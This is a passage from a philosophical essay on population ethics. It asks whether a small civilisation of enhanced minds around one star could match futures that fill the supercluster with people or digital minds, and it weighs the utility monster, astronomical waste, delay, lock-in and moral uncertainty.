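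Averaging welfare over future lives favors only enhancement, so as long as a is above zero, the best future has one mind with all the resources. If the average also covers the 117 billion people born so far, at an assumed welfare of 10, a century of the Core future with everyone at 1,000 raises the average to 88. A second century raises it to about 155. No number of additional lives at 100 could raise it that high. In a universe with a large enough background population, averaging works almost like adding, and the core's small population is again a disadvantage.

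Substitution is much easier on a variable-value view with a low ceiling. One such view sets value at total welfare divided by n + K. If nobody else has ever lived and K is 10^9, the Core future matches the Digital one when its welfare per person rises from 100 to 110, which medicine and a long life might achieve. If K is 10^12, welfare per person must rise to about 10,100.

On the Saturation View, which discounts experiences that resemble existing ones, it may not matter how many minds have the experiences. When the view counts experiences instead of lives, one mind with a billion different experiences can contribute as much as a billion minds with one each. A major reason MacAskill gives in the Forethought draft for counting experiences is that counting lives would recommend helping people with very unusual lives before people with common ones, even if the second group were worse off and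 would gain more.

If each experience reaches at most 10^-24 of the available value, covering all of it takes about 30,000 times as many experiences as ten billion people have in a century. Minds that ran 30,000 times faster could have that many, but almost all of their experiences would have to differ, and many would have to be unlike anything a human can feel. Greater intensity is a poor substitute for variety. The draft allows a better experience to spread its value over a wider range of similar types, but it limits that range, so one kind of bliss can't cover the whole landscape, however intense. If saturation is soft, variety isn't enough either, because each region needs an enormous amount of welfare before it is nearly full.

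### The utility monster

Ten billion minds that could replace 10^38 would each be something like Robert Nozick's utility monster. In 1974 Nozick imagined a being that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone to give it everything, which he considered an embarrassment for the theory. Dourado's *Building a better utility monster* describes this as increasing marginal utility of wealth, meaning that each additional dollar does the monster more good than the last. In the formula, a is then above 1, and one mind should have all the resources.

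The core could take the other stars to support utility monsters without reducing any conscious being's welfare, because the machines that hold those stars feel nothing. Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, separates Nozick's objection from general complaints about demanding sacrifices or violating rights, which leaves the apparent absurdity of letting one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's. Shulman and Bostrom describe Nicholas Agar's related worry that humans have reason not to create beings with a stronger claim to scarce resources than their own. That worry could divide the core if only some of its members had enhanced minds, but not if all of them did.

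Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine the utility monster, because its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. The gap between it and us would resemble the one between us and a barely conscious oyster. The core's members would need to exceed the best human life by a much larger factor. But an oyster can't imagine Haydn's life, so our failure to imagine a life like the monster's is poor evidence that it's impossible. Shulman and Bostrom also rely on many different improvements, some of them purely quantitative, so their case doesn't depend on imagining a single extreme pleasure.

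Chappell suspects there is a ceiling on how well one individual's life can go. Even if nobody aged, it would seem irrational to trade fifty more good years for a 50% chance of a hundred and a 50% chance of instant death. So a hundred good years don't seem to be worth twice as much as fifty. One explanation is that much of a life's value comes from central projects, which people can complete in a normal lifespan, and later years add little. If someone would take the gamble only when the chance of a hundred years was at least 70%, and only because the extra years add less value, then a hundred years are worth about 1.4 times as much as fifty. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5, with years in place of computing power. But caution about risking one's life could also explain the reluctance.

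Mathers has a different reason to expect a ceiling. It is hard to say what makes a pleasure in one mind more intense than a pleasure in another, and one of the more promising answers, in his view, implies that the most intense pleasure is equally intense in every conscious mind. For pleasure at any one moment, a would then be zero. A commenter named Michael replied that we could copy a human brain and change it step by step, making its experiences more intense each time. He also raised a problem for treating every mind's range as equal. Suppose your worst pain is 40 times as intense as your best pleasure, while my worst pain is only 20 times as intense as my best pleasure. If our best pleasures are equally intense, your worst pain must be twice as intense as mine, so our ranges can't be equal. Mathers conceded that such differences probably rule out the simple version of his proposal.

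Chappell's main argument replaces Nozick's utility monster with a creature that cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this creature a year of agony. It then seems right to give the creature every unowned resource, which shows that one individual's interests can outweigh everyone else's. Nozick's original case may seem absurd only because readers picture a being that can't in fact get much happier, or because they give priority to the worse off.

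This defense also creates a problem for a small core. Chappell follows Parfit in thinking that the badness of suffering has no plausible cap, even if happiness within a life does. If so, a few enhanced minds could contain as much misery as a vast population but not as much joy.

*Humans are utility monsters* points out that many people would find it repugnant to wipe out humanity to save any number of nematode worms, because humans are far more intelligent and emotionally complex. There may be 10^20 nematodes. If ten billion humans outweigh all of them, each human outweighs at least ten billion worms. By the same reasoning, a being that stood to us as we stand to worms would outweigh at least ten billion of us. That is a thousandth of what each member of the core needs to match the Settled future, but it is only a lower bound. People may also side with humans because they are human themselves,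 and they might drop the principle if they were in the worms' position.

### Haydn and the oyster

Even if one life could contain 10^15 units of welfare, it might not be a life anyone should want. Crisp (1997) illustrates this in a guide to John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism, where a soul in heaven chooses between two lives on Earth. It can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who is successful, cheerful and popular and dies at 77, or an oyster that feels only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, for as long as the soul likes. The oyster never gets bored, so each year adds as much welfare as the last. If Haydn's life is worth 100 units and the oyster gains a thousandth of a unit a year, the oyster's life contains more welfare after 100,000 years.

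Many people would choose Haydn's life over the oyster's, however long the oyster lived. If they are right, a designer could give the core's members astronomical scores by making them very fast or very long-lived and keeping them mildly content, but their lives would still be worse than ours. Crisp notes that many theories other than hedonism have the same problem if they measure all goods on one scale. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, subtitled "Be An Eternal Oyster", takes the other side. People may prefer Haydn's life because they have trouble grasping large numbers, which some philosophers also blame for the Repugnant Conclusion's bad reputation.

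Mill answered that some pleasures are better in kind. One pleasure is higher than another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other. Kraut (2024) gives a similar reply to an earlier version of the oyster case by the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. Kraut argues that enough of the goods unique to humans is better than any amount of the lower goods an oyster can have.

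This view could make substitution easier, even though it looks like a defense of ordinary human lives. Crisp argues that "higher" is a relative term. He would prefer the taste of a certain café's cappuccino to any amount of scratching an itch, but he would not give up reading philosophy for any amount of the cappuccino. The ranking might continue above philosophy and Haydn. If enhanced minds had goods that no quantity of human goods could match, and the ranking applied across lives as well as within them, ten billion such minds would be better than the Digital future, and they might not need the other stars. Mill's test can't yet support this, because nobody has experienced both kinds of good. The view would also face the same objection about tiny probabilities as Parfit's lexical view.

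### Priority to the worse off

The prioritarian curve, which flattens as welfare rises, is bad for a core of extremely happy minds. Suppose that the moral value of a life is its welfare raised to a power p, which is below 1. The formula for the total becomes

A^p × R^(ap) × m^(1−ap)

The two exponents, p and a, multiply. If p is 0.5 (a square root) and a is 1, reducing 10^38 minds to 10^10 divides moral value by 10^14, even though total welfare stays the same. With p still at 0.5, one giant mind is best only if a is above 2.

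The obvious reply is that people left out of a small core are not badly off, because they never exist. Giving priority to the worse off is most compelling as a rule for helping existing people, but the formula also makes it a reason to create more people. Someone can accept the rule for existing people and reject that extension. Chappell adds that a utilitarian can treat the intuition in favor of the worse off as a useful rule of thumb, since resources usually do more good for people who have less.

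Giving priority to worse-off individuals doesn't protect ordinary people from being replaced by a larger and happier population. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) imagines that the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. If a life's value is the square root of its welfare, each digital mind is worth 10 times as much as the human, and the ten together are worth 100 times as much. Total, average and ordinary prioritarian views all count each such replacement as an improvement, so they recommend repeating it until no humans are left.

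Hong would give priority to groups instead. The more welfare a group has in total, the less an additional unit counts:

V = g(W₁) + g(W₂)

W₁ is the total welfare of humans, W₂ is the total welfare of the digital minds, and g is a curve that flattens as it rises. In one of Hong's examples, a habitat would give 100 polar bears 5 units of welfare each per year. Replacing it with a shopping mall would give 1,000 people one extra unit each. The mall would produce twice as much welfare, but many people would keep the bears, which Hong attributes to the bears' low welfare as a group.

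If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of all resources if g is a square root, and half if g is a logarithm. In the supercluster, 0.1% is ten billion stars, enough for 10^20 people at the density of the Settled future. So the theory is a reason to keep humans alongside enhanced minds, but not a reason to keep the human population small.

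The theory depends heavily on how people are divided into groups. If each person is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it may be no different from the total view. It could also count oppression as an improvement. Treating bald people slightly worse could split a society into two groups, each on a steeper part of the curve, and the total could rise. Hong blocks this by making outcomes with different groups incomparable, so creating a group of enhanced minds makes the world neither better nor worse. Once they exist, though, losing humanity would be worse. It is unclear what the theory implies if the people in the core enhance themselves. If they still belong to the human group, no group has disappeared, and the theory gives them no reason to stop.

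Parfit's view of personal identity, by contrast, favors substitution. He argues that a person's life is unified only by relations between its experiences, with no deeper fact about whose they are. He thinks this makes it more plausible to care more about the quality of experiences and less about who has them. Whether the same experiences were divided among ten billion giant lives or 10^38 ordinary ones would then matter less than most people assume. But the same view also makes it more plausible that later happiness can't fully compensate for earlier suffering in the same life. A million years of bliss might then not make up for an earlier hour of agony in a giant mind's life, even if its total welfare were high.

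### Goods that need company

Friendship, love and conversation need at least two people, so a single mind with all the resources would have none of them. In the formula, going from two minds to one raises total welfare by about 7% when a is 1.1. If the two get more than about 7% of their welfare from each other's company, both should exist.

This argument supports having several minds, but it doesn't require a large population. A million people form about 5 × 10^11 possible pairs, and no one could befriend more than a tiny fraction of the others. Families, orchestras and research teams would fit in such a population. Defending the Digital future this way would require a good that needs trillions of participants. A civilization with an immense range of cultures might be one, but its value may come from variety, and a smaller number of very long-lived people could create much of that variety.

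The mix of goods within each life may be a greater obstacle. Boredom is part of what moves people from one good thing to another, and Mathers points out that a digital mind that never tired of a pleasure might never stop repeating it. A hedonist could count that as a very good life, but on theories in which the best lives balance different goods, it could be worse than a human one. Mathers has the same concern about minds that pursue friendship, achievement or virtue to an extreme and have little of anything else. If a good life needs these goods in roughly fixed proportions, the good that can increase least limits how good the life can be. Moral virtue has an upper limit, so a mind with a billion times our knowledge might have a life only slightly better than that of a wise and decent person.

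## Whether keeping the conscious population small is astronomical waste

If a few enhanced minds can't replace a vast population, a civilization that keeps its conscious population small gives up most of the good lives its resources could support. Bostrom calls this kind of loss astronomical waste. He was concerned with delay, because the stars' energy disperses without supporting anyone until a civilization settles them. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste, people often use the term for the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly. Keeping the conscious population small only delays the additional lives if the population later grows, but rules them out if it never does.

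### The argument and its conditions

Bostrom argues roughly as follows:

- An advanced civilization could use the supercluster's resources to support an enormous number of lives.
- Those lives would be worth living.
- One person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are also happy.
- Welfare does not count for less because it comes later.
- So leaving the resources unused loses an enormous amount of value.

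By his figures, each second of delay means about 10^29 fewer digital lives, or more than 10^13 fewer lives if everyone is biological. The Core future contains as many lives in a billion years as the Settled future does in 53 minutes, or as the Digital future does in about three trillionths of a second.

The argument works with almost any account of welfare. Bostrom allows that a good life may consist of pleasure, meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. The conditions on how welfare is added up and discounted matter more, though he thinks both can be relaxed.

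Part of a population's value might come from its diversity, and each additional person might add less diversity than the last. Bostrom replies that the conclusion still holds if some significant part of the value adds up across people. Suppose 99% of the Core future's value comes from diversity, which doesn't increase with more people, and 1% from welfare, which adds up. The Settled future is then still worth about 10^11 times as much as the Core. But this reply doesn't work against someone who puts a ceiling on all value. On the Saturation View, for example, no part of the value keeps growing in proportion to the population.

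Bostrom also says the argument can tolerate some discounting of the future. The rate has to be very low. If welfare counts for 1% less each year, welfare 10,000 years from now counts for about 2 × 10^-44 of welfare today, enough to wipe out even the Digital future's advantage. At 0.001% a year, it still counts for about 90% as much as welfare today.

### When a small population counts as a catastrophe

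Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The Core future is not annihilation, since people survive and the machines are intelligent too. Whether it counts as drastic curtailment depends on what the potential was for. On the total view, a core that never grows is about as drastic as curtailment could be while leaving anyone alive. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* similarly concludes that, on many views that value creating good lives, never creating super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe.

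Someone who averages welfare over future lives would disagree, because the Core future already has the highest average of the four. The word "catastrophe" therefore adds nothing to the case against a small core, because people have to decide how value depends on population size before they can apply the word.

One online essay uses "tragic curtailment" to mean a future in which digital minds without experience fill the galaxy while a very small human population lives on, either in luxury or in the service of the machines. The essay also describes a successful future, in which unfeeling machines do the unpleasant work and all humans live in luxury. If the small population lives in luxury too, the only clear difference between the two futures is the number of people, and the essay doesn't specify how many would be enough. Its claim that the small population is far worse "definitely under consequentialism"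 is too strong, because consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes but can rank those outcomes by average welfare.

A civilization could also end up with a small conscious population by accident. In *The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, Shiller (2022) worries that companies will sell digital friends and pets that seem conscious before experts agree on what consciousness is. Most people would judge these products by their behavior, as they do with dogs and cats. Once the public accepted them as conscious, companies would have little reason to find out whether they were, and the cheapest convincing product might feel nothing. The mistake would be hard to correct, because people would have to stop counting their own digital friends and relatives as beings who matter. The systems, trained on how humans talk, might also insist that they were conscious.

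Shiller thinks most of the welfare the future could contain plausibly belongs to digital minds, so this mistake would lose most of it, and people might never find out. They would believe they lived in the Digital future when they lived in the Core future, or in the Empty one if the last biological people had died out. A civilization that keeps its core small on purpose loses just as much welfare while the limit lasts, but its people know what they are giving up. If they later learn how to create conscious digital minds, they can do so without first having to reclassify 10^38 apparent citizens.

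Aaron Bergman, a commenter on Shiller's essay, thought it would be worse to miss astronomical suffering in digital systems that people wrongly believed felt nothing. Shiller considers this less likely, because suffering is a specialized state that evolved for a particular role, and engineers probably wouldn't recreate it by accident. His argument is speculative, as he says of the whole topic. The danger is especially relevant to a deliberate core, because its people have no reason to check on the welfare of machines they believe feel nothing.

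### Waste compared with what

Keeping the conscious population small wastes lives only if those lives could have been lived, so the Core future's share of what was possible depends on which of the larger futures are feasible.

| What is feasible | Most conscious lives a century | Core future's share |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious digital minds across the supercluster | 10^38 | 10^-28 |
| Only biological people, across the supercluster | 10^23 | 10^-13 |
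| Only biological people, around 100 stars | 10^12 | 1% |
| Only biological people, around one star | 10^10 | 100% |

If digital minds can't be conscious, the ceiling falls from 10^38 to 10^23, and most of the value supposedly wasted was never possible. The Core future would still be wasteful unless people also couldn't settle other stars. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a spacecraft traveling between groups of galaxies would have to survive for millions of years, and that such journeys would be particularly difficult for biological humans. Machines might get around this by carrying human cells and raising people on arrival.

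Uncertainty about consciousness does little to support the case for the core if we go by expected totals. Someone who gives digital minds a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious should expect the Digital future to contain 10^35 conscious lives a century, a trillion times as many as the Settled one. By this reasoning, they should fill every star system with digital minds instead of people unless the chance is below one in 10^15. If digital minds turned out not to be conscious, they would have built the Empty future. Reserving 1% of the stars for biological people would guarantee 10^21 conscious lives a century and lower the expected number of digital lives by only 1%.

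### Who loses when nobody is created

Another reply to Bostrom is that no one in the Core future is worse off because other people were never born. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who matters to the choice. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, distinguish two versions. Presentism counts only past and present people, while necessitarianism counts only those who will exist whatever we choose. If the same ten billion people would live equally well in the Core and Settled futures, both versions rank the two as equally good. The additional 10^23 people in the Settled future don't affect the ranking, and deciding not to create them would wrong nobody.

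On this view, extinction would be a huge loss, but it would not dominate every other concern, whereas on the total view it does. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, and he compared that loss to the harm from ongoing poverty, hunger and disease.

Strict person-affecting views have a serious drawback. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such views give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, because our policies affect which people will be born. For the same reason, these views are a weak defense of the core. If expansion would harm only people born centuries from now, and the decision to expand changes who those people are, nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. A person-affecting view therefore protects members of the core who are alive at the time of the decision,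 but not their distant descendants.

A milder version gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. It would take an extraordinary weight to favor the core. Suppose that expansion would cost all ten billion existing people their entire welfare of 100 and create one century of the Settled future. Anyone who counts new people at all should consider this an improvement unless an existing person's welfare counts more than 10^13 times as much as a new person's. (Rights could still forbid it.)

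Bostrom also argues that wasted resources can be a loss for people who already exist, because some of them might live long enough to use them. In 2003 he thought it unwise to put the probability of this below 1%, given how often technological forecasts fail. He conceded that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, so extra resources might be worth little. But advanced technology could turn those resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and it isn't clear that further gains in these must stop adding value. A 1% chance of gaining a billion years at one unit of welfare a year is worth 10^7 units, or 100,000 excellent lives.

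This reply counts against leaving the stars to unfeeling machines, but it doesn't favor a larger population. On a person-affecting view, the Core future wastes resources if its ten billion people live modestly around one star when each of them could benefit from a thousand. They could avoid the waste by using the stars themselves, and having more children might leave less for each of them.

Person-affecting views also make speed more important. A total utilitarian can accept a long delay because the same number of lives can come later. People who die during the delay don't benefit from what follows, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the number of people who will die of old age while society proceeds carefully.

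### Ten thousand years of waiting

On the total view, how long the core stays small matters far less than whether it ever grows. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically affect last for years or decades. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years takes up 1% of it.

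Delaying expansion by 10 million years is about as bad as one percentage point of existential risk, so keeping the core small for 10,000 years is about as bad as 0.001 percentage points. If the Digital future was possible all along, that wait prevents 10^40 lives, 10^23 times as many as the Core future would contain in a billion years. But a billion years of the Digital future contains 10^45 lives, so 99.999% of them can still exist after the wait.

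Later estimates of how fast resources become unavailable suggest that waiting loses even less. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2013 that the loss is about one part in 10 billion a year. The universe is roughly 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if its resources were decaying much faster than that. Ord calculates from the expansion of space that the region we can affect shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and each year some of them get so far away that even light sent from here could never reach them.

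| Estimate | Loss a year | Loss from waiting 10,000 years | Delay that costs 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 10 million years |
| Ord | 1 in 5 billion | 0.0002% | 50 million years |
| Christiano | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001% | 100 million years |

Ord's figure amounts to a loss of about three galaxies a year, or 30,000 over the whole wait. He still sees no reason to rush, because a year's delay makes up for the lost galaxies if it improves what the civilization does in each remaining galaxy by one part in five billion. The losses become serious only with much longer delays. After a billion years about 20% of the galaxies are out of reach, and after 150 billion years only our own group of 55 galaxies is left. These numbers depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

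Bostrom's estimate covers the use of resources during the delay, while Ord's covers galaxies that nobody can reach afterward. Galaxies can still be lost in the Core future, even though the machines have already settled the stars, because a message can't travel faster than light. If the core waits a billion years before telling its machines to create conscious minds, the message will never reach about a fifth of the galaxies that were within reach at the start. The machines in those galaxies could create minds only if they already had instructions to do so. This doesn't affect the four example futures much, because the supercluster is close enough to stay within reach for far longer than a billion years.

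There could be good reasons to wait. Shiller says that consciousness researchers have made little progress toward agreement since 1990, and that their views on what is conscious range from nothing to everything. He doubts that they will agree within 30 years. If 10,000 years of research lowered the chance of filling the supercluster with zombies by one percentage point, the gain would be a thousand times the loss from the delay, by Bostrom's ratio.

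### How a temporary limit could become permanent

This calculation assumes that the limit ends on time. If it has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss is about one percentage point, a thousand times the loss from the 10,000-year delay. The delay would be the larger loss only if the chance of permanence were below one in 100,000.

It is hard to be that confident in any institution. A population limit has to hold for hundreds of generations, even though some people will want more children or want to create digital minds. The stronger the institution that enforces the limit, the harder it may be to remove. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, lists early lock-in among the main ways to lose a very good future, and warns that a majority could ban things it doesn't value but a minority values highly. People in the core who were content with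 ten billion neighbors could vote to ban conscious machines forever.

The population might also stay small without any law requiring it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people. They write that, from a total utilitarian perspective, smaller families have arguably already caused an enormous loss of welfare. People in the core could also choose small families in every generation. Ord warns that a civilization's values may drift until it no longer pursues its original aims. After 10,000 years, people in the core might have forgotten why anyone had wanted it to grow.

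MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break, so the founders of a core could set a binding date for the limit on its size to expire. But they could also use such a contract to make the limit permanent, and a fixed expiry date would end the limit even if people later found a good reason to extend it.

Extinction is the other danger. If the core has a one in a thousand chance of dying out each century, it has about a 10% chance of dying out during the 10,000 years. The extinction risk added by keeping the population small has to be below about one in 10 million a century for it to cause less expected loss than the delay.

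Ord explains that a large civilization could be safer because independent settlements around many stars can survive disasters that destroy some of them. But this safety comes from spreading people out, and a core can do that without growing. Ten billion people could live in 10,000 settlements of a million each. If each settlement had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be 10^-10,000.

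The main danger is a failure that hits every settlement at once. Ord mentions wars and ideologies that spread from one place to another. In a civilization run by AI, a more obvious cause would be a flaw shared by all the machines, and adding people would do little to protect against it. If the machines still served the core's aims, they could use stored genetic material to bring people back after extinction. The core's long-term survival therefore depends more on the reliability of the machines than on the number of people.

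### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

People disagree so deeply about population ethics that it would be unwise to rely entirely on one theory. Greaves and Ord ask how someone should rank outcomes while unsure which theory is correct. They reject the rule of following whichever theory seems most likely. If someone has 10% confidence in their favorite theory and less in each of the others, that rule could lead them to choose an option they are 90% sure is much worse.

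They instead treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each theory, take the difference in value between the two options, multiply it by the probability that the theory is true, and add up the results:

p₁ × [V₁(B) − V₁(A)] + p₂ × [V₂(B) − V₂(A)] + …

If the sum is positive, B has the higher expected moral value. An unlikely theory can determine the result if the choice is extremely important under that theory.

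On the total view, the value of settling more worlds keeps growing with the number of people who would live there, while on the average, variable-value and person-affecting views, the case against settling them never exceeds some fixed amount. So if the settlements can be large enough, any nonzero confidence in the total view outweighs the other theories.

Greaves and Ord give an example in which people could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Each planet would have a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To start the project, everyone alive would give up 10% of their quality of life for a century. If a unit of welfare for an existing person has the same value on both theories, the net gain from settlement on the total view is about 100 million times the loss on a person-affecting view. Settlement therefore has the higher expected value if someone's confidence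 in the total view is more than about a hundred-millionth of their confidence in the person-affecting one.

If ten billion people in the Core future each gave up 10% of their welfare for a century, they would lose 10^11 units. One century of the Settled future is worth 10^25 units, so it would offset that loss even if we were only 10^-14 times as confident that the total view is true as that it is false. For the Digital future, the figure is 10^-29. Nobody who has read the arguments for the total view could reasonably be that sure it is false.

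### Objections to letting the largest number decide

The calculation needs a common scale, and the theories may not supply one. Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people at welfare 50 with a population of 16 at 25. The larger population is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view. With equal confidence in both views, it has the higher expected value:

½ × 200 + ½ × (−25) = 87.5

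But we could multiply every number on the average view by a million without changing how it ranks anything, and then the result would be about −12.5 million and the smaller population would rank higher. This is a serious problem for including the average view, which measures something quite different from the total and person-affecting views, but less of a problem for comparing those two with each other, because they seem to agree about the value of helping people who already exist.

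One response is to scale the theories so that each has equal influence, for example by making the difference between the best and worst options the same size under every theory. Greaves and Ord concede that very large populations might then no longer determine the outcome, depending on the details. They leave open whether this would happen in realistic choices about space.

Another objection is that the stakes keep growing on critical-level views as well as on the total view. Someone who is 40% confident in the total view and 10% confident in a view with a critical level of α gets the same expected values as someone who is 50% confident in a view with a critical level of α/5. Greaves and Ord accept that this could reverse their result if the effective critical level is high enough. For lives at welfare level 100, that takes extreme assumptions. If someone is nine times as confident in the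 total view as in the critical-level view, the critical level would have to be above 1,000.

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, raises the same point about asymmetric views, on which bad lives or suffering count for more. Suppose each life contains 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and someone splits their confidence between the total view and strict negative utilitarianism. If both views use the same scale, another life has positive expected value unless the person is more than 91% confident in the negative view. But if they have any confidence in a threshold view of suffering, that view determines the result for any population likely to contain suffering beyond the threshold.

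This makes the method look fanatical, a problem that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss in part of a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Someone who would refuse to give up 10% of everyone's welfare for a one in 10^13 chance of the Settled future has a similar reason to refuse when that number is instead their confidence in a moral theory. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that readers may see their result as evidence against the method, and they have some sympathy with that reaction. They also leave out theories on which some outcomes can't be compared, so the result doesn't cover people who think that adding good lives makes the world neither better, worse nor equally good.

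I think the result makes it hard to justify a permanent limit on the conscious population by citing doubt about the total view. It is a much weaker reason to use every available star for one purpose, because people who are uncertain can divide the stars among different purposes.

### Dividing the stars

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be over 90% as good as giving humans everything, because 0.01% of those resources is still far more than humanity has today.

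A billion stars make up 0.01% of the supercluster's stars, and the Core future's people need only one. A total utilitarian who left them that star would give up one ten-trillionth of the supercluster, so providing for the core takes almost no resources away from a vast population. Ten billion people can live just as well alongside 10^38 digital minds that leave them alone, so anyone who wants to keep the *total* conscious population small has to object to the existence of those other minds.

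That condition could be hard to meet. If digital minds had the same right to a basic income as people, there could be so many of them that an equal payment would be less than a human needs to survive. In a democracy, they would also have nearly all the votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying, which they compare to the rules people would probably adopt if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They also consider creating mostly digital minds that live well and want to protect human rights, though they acknowledge that it may be wrong to design someone's preferences so that they will consent.

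The compromise also does little for people who think more lives of this kind make the world worse, since to them filling 99.99% of the stars is almost as bad as filling all of them. The measures against extreme misery that Shulman and Bostrom recommend would help people who mainly fear terrible lives, but not those who think no benefit can justify any suffering.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think groups with different values could reach such divisions by trade. In their example, most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. The trade works because the majority is easy to satisfy. People who want a small, flourishing core would be ideal trading partners, as long as they don't mind what happens elsewhere.

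Trade does much less for two groups that both want as many resources as possible. If one wants to fill the galaxies with bliss and the other with wisdom, they might agree to create beings who have both. But if each has a very specific idea of the best mind, Forethought's essay suggests that neither will gain much by trading. Threats are a greater danger. Someone could threaten to create suffering minds unless a group that cares about suffering hands over resources, and even a few threats carried out could cancel much of the value that trade had produced.

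Agreement might also be harder to reach if the core waits 10,000 years to bargain. People who still have unmet personal needs may settle for enough to live well, but once they are extremely rich, they may want ever more galaxies.

A very small core might do the same, because fewer people would hold fewer moral views. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider trade promising even if only a small minority holds the correct view and wants to act on it, as long as that minority is at least about one person in a million. At that rate, a core of ten billion would contain about 10,000 such people, but a randomly chosen core of one million would have a 37% chance of containing none.
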